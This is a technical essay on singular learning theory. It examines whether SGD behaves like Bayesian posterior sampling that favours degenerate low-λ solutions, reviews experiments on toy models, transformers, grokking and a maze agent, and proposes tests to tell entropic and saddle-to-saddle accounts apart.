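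SGD might be sampling a posterior at some other temperature. *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025) describes SGD with a fixed step size as balancing loss against entropy, at a temperature that rises with the step size. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD would match the standard sampling equation if its noise were equally strong in all directions and didn't change as the weights moved, but real SGD noise is stronger in some directions than in others. Zhang and colleagues' 2018 paper on energy–entropy competition found that SGD reached wider minima than gradient descent with uniform noise, so changing the temperature alone may not be enough to reconcile SGD with posterior sampling.

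### The same predictions with a different λ

Even a perfect match in predictions wouldn't show that SGD tends to find solutions with a low λ. Mingard and colleagues count all networks that give the same 100 labels as one function, but these networks can differ in λ, for example because only some have spare units. The posterior could give more probability to the more degenerate networks while SGD found the others more often, and comparing labels wouldn't reveal the difference. We can't use the Gaussian process to test this, because it has no finite set of weights whose λ we could measure.

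The linear regression example shows that gradient descent can match the posterior even without any preference for degeneracy. Every solution in that example has the same learning coefficient λ, so none is more degenerate than another. Gradient descent still ends at an exact posterior sample, and its endpoints vary because its starting points vary.

The other comparisons also test volume more directly than λ. Pakman and colleagues count networks whose weights are either −1 or 1. Such weights can't change by arbitrarily small amounts, so the volume law doesn't apply. Yang and colleagues use continuous weights, but they measure the volume at a given training loss. Finding λ would require knowing how quickly the volume shrinks as the loss approaches its minimum. These studies therefore bear mainly on Skalse's account, in which SGD picks functions roughly in proportion to their volume.

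Estimating λ near a trained network doesn't answer the question either, because the usual method samples only the neighbourhood of the solution that SGD found. It can show that this solution is degenerate, but not whether samples from the whole posterior would be more or less so. A direct test would use a network small enough to sample its whole posterior, as Chen and colleagues did with the toy model. We could then train the same network many times on the same data, estimate λ around the trained and sampled solutions with the same settings, and compare the two distributions of estimates.

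## Does training show the same tradeoff over time?

Most comparisons between SGD and the posterior cover only the end of training. We can also estimate λ at many points during a run and check whether it changes as we would expect from the tradeoff. We can look for two patterns, which have different counterparts in the Bayesian theory.

In one pattern, λ rises as the loss falls, which is also how the posterior shifts as n grows. In the other, λ falls while the training loss stays level. The posterior for a fixed training set doesn't change, so this looks more like a sampler moving from an improbable solution towards the bulk of the posterior.

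A fall in λ while the loss stays level would be stronger evidence of the tradeoff than a rise in λ while the loss falls. If more accurate solutions tend to have a higher λ, almost any training method that reduces the loss will also raise λ. But if a method only reduces the loss, there is no obvious reason for λ to fall once the loss has stopped falling.

### Staircases in the toy model

Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior of the toy model of superposition and also trained the model with SGD, using 1,000 training examples, batches of 20 and 4,500 passes through the data. They started each run very close to a 4-gon so that it would pass through several high-loss solutions early on. In a second experiment, they started 400 runs from samples of the posterior at n = 100. They estimated λ during training with SGLD.

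The loss dropped suddenly from one plateau to the next, and the plateaus matched the values Chen and colleagues had calculated for the polygons. The estimated λ jumped at each drop, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". One sequence of solutions passed through two variants of the 4-gon, then the 5-gon, then the 5⁺-gon.

The estimates of λ are rough. Some were negative for the most degenerate solutions, which is impossible for a true λ, though Chen and colleagues say the estimates still put the solutions in the right order. The estimator assumes the network is at a local minimum. If there is a downhill direction nearby, SGLD can reach weights with a lower loss than the starting point, which can make the estimate negative.

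### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues propose that if training moves from one phase to another, the posterior also shifts between those two phases at some sample size n. They call this the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It doesn't equate training steps with n, and it allows for posterior shifts that don't occur in training.

The hypothesis would fail if training moved to a phase with both a lower loss and a lower λ. The posterior would then favor the new phase at every sample size (ignoring constants), so it would never switch between the two phases. Chen and colleagues found that λ rose in every transition they observed. For two transitions between variants of the 4-gon, however, they couldn't tell whether the posterior makes the corresponding switch, because the constant terms matter at such small n.

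The larger gap is that they never saw SGD move from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, which is the clearest switch in the sampled posterior. The posterior favors the 6-gon once there are about 650 examples, and these runs had 1,000. Their possible explanations are that the two regions are far apart, that a high-loss barrier separates them, or that the move is very unlikely at each step.

SGD moved from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon, even though the formula never ranks the 5⁺-gon above the 6-gon. This is compatible with the hypothesis because the two leading terms of the free energy rank the 5⁺-gon above the 5-gon once n exceeds about 1,600. A transition can therefore have a Bayesian antecedent and still take the network to a solution that the posterior for its own training set doesn't favour.

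These runs also show that we can't treat n as the number of examples SGD has processed. If we could, the switch to the 6-gon should have come after about 650 examples, or 33 steps, but it didn't happen in 4,500 passes through the data.

### Transformers and a mouse in a maze

The same approach works on larger networks, where nobody can calculate λ exactly. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) estimated λ throughout the training of transformers in two settings and used changes in the estimate to divide training into stages. Most stages coincided with interpretable changes in the network's internal structure and behaviour. This is good evidence that λ tracks real changes in how networks develop, but weaker evidence for the tradeoff, because λ could track what a network is learning without being the reason it learns in that order.

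*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals et al., 2026) extends the free energy formula to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards instead of correct answers. It replaces the loss with regret, which is how much less reward the network gets on average than the best it could get. The proof covers deterministic environments in which the network can represent an optimal policy, a rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward possible.

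They tested the idea on a simulated mouse that looks for cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random place in the rest. Training usually went through three policies, and the average estimate of λ over 25 networks rose with each one:

| Policy | Estimated λ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Move up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
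| Go to the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| Go straight to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

Elliott and colleagues also varied the discount factor, which sets how much less later rewards are worth. When delay reduced a reward's value by less, networks took longer to leave the first policy, and in some settings they skipped the second one. We would expect both results from the tradeoff. A smaller reduction in regret needs more data to justify the same increase in λ, and the posterior skips an intermediate solution if it reduces regret too little for the λ it adds. But a smaller reduction in regret also means a weaker gradient, so we would expect gradient descent to be slower even if λ had no effect.

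### A general solution that gives way to memorisation

In the mouse's case, the later policies are better in every way. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) studies a case in which the earlier solution generalises more widely. Each input to the transformer was a sequence of 16 examples from a noisy linear function with eight coefficients, and the transformer had to predict each output from the examples before it. The coefficients always came from a fixed list of M possible sets, and the researchers varied M from 1 to 32,768.

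One good way to do this is ridge regression, which estimates the coefficients from the examples in the sequence and shrinks them towards zero. It works for any linear function. Another good way is to memorise the list and work out which sets of coefficients fit the sequence best. This is more accurate on the training distribution but less accurate on functions that aren't on the list.

For intermediate values of M, the transformers first approached ridge regression and then moved towards the memorised list, so their error on new functions fell and then rose. Carroll and colleagues explain this as a tradeoff that changes during training, in which ridge regression is the simpler but less accurate solution. They report that estimates of λ support this explanation.

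The tradeoff could also explain why M matters. Memorising 1,000 sets of coefficients means storing 8,000 numbers, which could add up to 4,000 to λ if each one needed its own quadratic direction. Memorising also helps less as M grows, because a long enough list of random functions is hard to distinguish from all possible functions. Both effects raise the critical sample size, so ridge regression should last longer when M is large.

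As in the staircases, the loss on the training distribution falls and complexity rises in this example, even though the network goes from generalising to memorising.

As with the mouse, there are explanations that don't involve the posterior. Carroll and colleagues mention Nguyen and Reddy's model of a related classification task, in which networks learn to use the examples in the sequence faster than they memorise labels.

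### When λ falls and the training loss doesn't

Grokking is the best-known case of a network changing its solution after it fits the training data. The network gets every training example right early on but does badly on new ones. Much later, its test accuracy suddenly improves. Researchers often study this with addition modulo a prime p, where the network trains on some of the p² possible sums and is tested on the rest.

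*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* trained two-layer networks with squared activations on this task. With p = 53, the estimate of λ, averaged over 100 random starts, rose to a peak and then declined. During the decline, training accuracy barely changed while test accuracy rose sharply. The estimates used only the training data, so the fall in λ was not just another way of measuring test performance.

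It is less clear that λ itself fell during the jump in test accuracy. The average curvature of the loss also peaked before the jump and then fell along with the estimate, and a general flattening would lower the estimate even if the true λ stayed the same. But after both accuracies had levelled off, the curvature began to rise while the estimate kept falling, so flattening can't easily explain that later decline.

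The paper also derives formulas for λ, but these don't show that it should fall. For a network with K hidden units that has learned the task, λ is K(3p − 1)/2 if the solution has no special structure. For a network that has memorised the examples, the formula gives at most pK/2. With p = 53 and K = 1,024:

| Solution | λ from the formula |
|---|---|
| Memorising | at most 27,136 |
| Generalising | 80,896 |
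| Half the number of weights (d/2) | 81,408 |

The generalising solution has about three times the λ of the memorising one, partly because the formula for the memorising solution treats the first layer as frozen. This leaves out two-thirds of the weights, so the comparison isn't fair. The generalising solution would have the lower λ if it effectively used fewer than about 344 of the 1,024 units. The paper allows for this and describes its formula as a reference value that a real network may fall below.

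The generalising formula also can't be exact for this network, because it implies that the loss is quadratic in 161,792 directions. The weights have only 148,877 output values to fit, 53 for each of the 53² possible inputs.

In the same experiments, the final λ grew in proportion to the network's width, although networks of every width eventually generalised. The paper infers that a trained wide network isn't just a narrow one with spare units. This counts against the idea that a simple function leaves most units free and so gets a low λ. A wide network does have such a solution, but SGD didn't find it in these experiments.

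Weight decay is another complication, because its penalty could keep falling after the loss itself has levelled off. Gradually shrinking the weights could then take the network from memorising to generalising, and λ might fall as a side effect. Liu and colleagues had already connected grokking with the size of the weights. In Bayesian terms, weight decay belongs to the prior, so λ would not be the cause of the shift to generalising.

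### Predicting when a network will grok

If the free energy governed these transitions, it might also predict their timing. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested this using a rule from chemistry in which the logarithm of a reaction time depends linearly on an energy. He trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, and 168 of them grokked. Among those, the time between memorising and generalising varied with the change in free energy in the expected direction, but the fit was poor.

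He then tried 60 toy models of superposition. The slope of the relation changed sign depending on how he detected transitions, and he called the result inconclusive.

This isn't strong evidence against the tradeoff, because the test used the free-energy difference between the two solutions rather than the barrier between them. In chemistry, the speed of a reaction depends on the height of the barrier, while the difference determines how much of each state there is at equilibrium. Lakkapragada lists measuring such barriers as future work. Until they are measured, free energy can at best be used to rank two solutions. It can't be used to predict how long training will take to get from one to the other.

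He also mentions a regression problem in which a wide network that memorised the data had a lower λ than a model that generalised. The theory compares solutions within one model, and these two had different architectures, so the result doesn't contradict it. But it means that a low λ by itself isn't a sign of generalisation.

In the mouse experiments, λ rose and later fell within the same runs. After a network had learned to go straight to the cheese, its estimated λ gradually declined, though its policy and regret hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues saw this decline in every run and interpret it as SGD finding simpler representations of the same policy. An entropic preference would produce such a decline, but since the policy stays the same, the decline doesn't explain why the network learned that policy.

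### Changing λ through the data

All of these studies observe λ without controlling it. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tried to change which solution a network learns by modifying the data to alter each candidate's λ.

They trained small transformers to judge whether a string of brackets is correctly nested. The training set leaves out every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, such as "))((", so a network can fit the data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by just counting the brackets. The omitted strings reveal which rule a network has learned, because a network that checks nesting rejects them and one that counts accepts them.

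Wang and Murfet first measured how giving more weight to each training string would change λ around each solution. They then generated two kinds of strings to add:

- **Almost nested:** correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. These should raise λ for networks that check nesting.
- **Almost equal:** two brackets away from having equal numbers, with the closing brackets running ahead of the opening ones for much of the string. These should raise λ for networks that count.

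Both rules reject all of these strings, so adding them doesn't show which rule is right. Wang and Murfet trained 100 new networks on each dataset and tested them on the omitted strings. An accuracy near 1 means a network checks nesting, and an accuracy near 0 means it counts.

| Training data | Effect on estimated λ | Average accuracy on omitted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| With almost nested strings | Rose for nesting, barely changed for counting | 0.004 |
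| With almost equal strings | Fell for both, much more for nesting | 0.497 |

With the almost nested strings, all 100 networks learned to count. The almost equal strings had a weaker effect in the opposite direction. They were meant to raise λ for counting but instead lowered it for nesting. This still shifted the difference in λ between the two in favour of nesting, so more networks learned to check nesting.

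This is the best evidence so far that λ helps predict what SGD will learn, because in both cases the researchers changed something and the outcome moved in the direction the theory predicts.

The intervention changed more than λ, however. You can immediately tell that an almost nested string is wrong by counting its brackets, but its order looks correct until the last two characters. In an almost equal string, the counts are close but the order is wrong for much of the string. The added strings may therefore have made one rule easier for gradient descent to learn, regardless of how much volume each solution has. A good control would be to add strings that affect how quickly networks learn a rule but don't change the λ values.

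The mixture of outcomes on the original data is also hard to reconcile with sampling from a posterior. Both rules have zero training loss, so the odds between them should scale as n^Δλ. With 100,000 examples, a difference of 1 in λ would multiply the odds by 100,000. For the posterior to produce a mixture, the λ values would have to be almost equal or the constants would have to cancel the difference. It seems more likely that λ influences the outcome without determining it. Wang and Murfet describe the correspondence between SGD and the posterior as a hypothesis.

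### How noise can push weights towards degenerate solutions

If training does lower λ while the loss stays constant, this needs an explanation, because SGD takes small steps from its current weights and has no access to the volume of distant regions. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) describes a mechanism that needs only local information.

He models training as Langevin dynamics, in which the weights move downhill on the training loss while random noise pushes them equally in every direction:

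dX = −β ∇V(X) dt + √2 dB

Here X is the weights, V is the training loss, B is the random noise and β sets the strength of the loss's effect relative to the noise. Larsson considers the case where β is large and the weights start at a perfect fit, where V = 0. The weights then stay close to the set of perfect fits but can move along it.

His example is the loss V = x₁^(2k₁) x₂^(2k₂), which is zero along both axes. With k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 1, this becomes V = x₁⁴x₂². The loss rises as x₂² when we move off the horizontal axis, where x₂ = 0, so λ = 1/2 there. It rises as x₁⁴ when we move off the vertical axis, so λ = 1/4 there, which makes the vertical axis the more degenerate solution.

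Now start on the horizontal axis, some distance x₁ from the origin:

1. The noise keeps pushing x₂ away from zero and the loss keeps pulling it back. These pushes balance when βV averages 1/2, wherever we are on the axis.
2. Whenever x₂ isn't zero, the loss also has a slope in the x₁ direction, equal to 4V/x₁. It pushes x₁ towards the origin.
3. Putting in the average value of βV gives an average push of 2/x₁ towards the origin. This is 2 at a distance of 1 and 20 at a distance of 0.1.

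The weights therefore reach the origin and get trapped on the vertical axis, where they keep moving up and down. If k₁ = k₂, both axes have the same λ, and the weights stop at the crossing, where the multiplicity is higher.

This push is an entropy effect. At distance x₁, the range of x₂ with a low loss has a width proportional to 1/x₁², and the slope of the logarithm of this width is −2/x₁, which equals the average push. The loss is practically zero all along the axis, but the low-loss range is wider near the origin, so random motion tends to lead there.

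Larsson's theorem covers any non-negative analytic loss. It describes a random motion along each set of perfect fits that share the same λ and multiplicity. This motion can leave a set only by reaching a more degenerate one or by leaving the region under study. The network should therefore continue to the most degenerate solution it can reach while still fitting the data perfectly. This mechanism can't take the network between two solutions unless a path of perfect fits connects them.

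The result has other limits:

- **Convergence:** Larsson derives what the limiting motion should be but doesn't prove that the actual process converges to it. Joining the motions on different sets into one process is also heuristic.
- **Noise:** He assumes equal noise in every direction. SGD's noise comes from differences between examples, and it vanishes completely if a network fits every example exactly under squared loss. The pushing then stops.
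- **Analytic loss:** The proof doesn't cover ReLU networks.
- **Fixed data:** The λ in the theorem belongs to the training loss, while Watanabe's results on generalisation concern the population loss. Larsson lists connecting the two as an open problem.

The mechanism is also slow. With a step size of 0.001, one unit of time in Larsson's equation corresponds to a million training steps. In the example, the average time to reach the origin from x₁ = 1 is half a unit, or 500,000 steps. A mechanism this slow may fit gradual declines in λ late in training better than sudden transitions.

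### Stages without entropy

A simpler explanation for the staircases is that gradient descent starting from small weights can learn one part of a task at a time, even without noise, a prior or any effect of volume. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics. A saddle is a point where the slope of the loss is zero but some directions lead downhill, so training slows down near one.

We can see this in a network that has to learn two numbers, 2 and 1, and represents each as a product uv of two weights. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors. If u and v start out equal, gradient descent with very small steps changes their product q = uv according to

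dq/dt = 2q(s − q)

where s is the target. While q is small, it grows exponentially at a rate of 2s, so the network learns the larger number first:

| Starting weights | Time to reach half of 2 | Time to reach half of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| 0.0001 | 4.8 | 9.2 |

The loss starts at 2.5, drops to about 0.5 and stays there until the network learns the second number. Complexity, measured by how many numbers the network has learned, rises from zero to one and then to two. Here too, the loss falls in steps as complexity rises in steps.

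Chen and colleagues review the research behind this account, most of which concerns deep linear networks. During training, these networks learn the components of the target separately, starting with the strongest. Gissin and colleagues (2019) suggested that adding complexity only when necessary could help explain generalisation. Abbe and colleagues (2023) proved that SGD learns in stages of increasing complexity in a particular nonlinear model, and Chen and colleagues say this is the same process that they describe.

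Both accounts could be true. Chen and colleagues hope that the free energy formula will provide a theoretical basis for the ideas from deep linear networks. But if gradient descent alone produces the staircases, they are little evidence that volume plays any part in training.

### Telling the two accounts apart

The accounts differ most clearly once the training loss is flat. Without noise or weight decay, gradient descent stops when it reaches a perfect fit, so λ should stay constant. If noise pushes the weights towards regions with more room, λ should keep falling, and fall faster with more noise. One could test this by taking a network that fits its training data, turning off weight decay and continuing training with several levels of added noise. The grokking and mouse experiments didn't isolate noise in this way.

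Another difference is the effect of the starting weights. In the example with two numbers, making the starting weights ten times smaller lengthens the wait between the two stages from about 3.3 to 4.4 units of time. The posterior doesn't depend on where training starts, so a strong effect would suggest that the saddles cause the plateaus. Chen and colleagues started their main runs near a 4-gon instead of near zero, so those runs don't test this.

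We could also vary the amount of data. The posterior for a small training set may never favour the most accurate solution, however long we train. Saddle-to-saddle dynamics can go through all the same stages on a fixed training set, and even on an unlimited supply of data. The posterior for 1,000 examples doesn't change during training, but Chen and colleagues saw several transitions with n fixed at 1,000, as we would expect from saddles.

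The most informative experiment would test a case where the two accounts predict different learning orders. In the example with two numbers, the larger one has the stronger gradient and also reduces the loss more for the same increase in λ, so the network should learn it first under both accounts. Suppose instead that one feature lowers the loss by 0.02 and adds 10 to λ, while another lowers it by 0.005 and adds only 1. Based on the two leading terms of the free energy, the posterior should add the second feature at about 1,500 examples and the first at about 4,200. But if the first feature also has the stronger gradient when training starts from small weights, gradient descent should learn it first.
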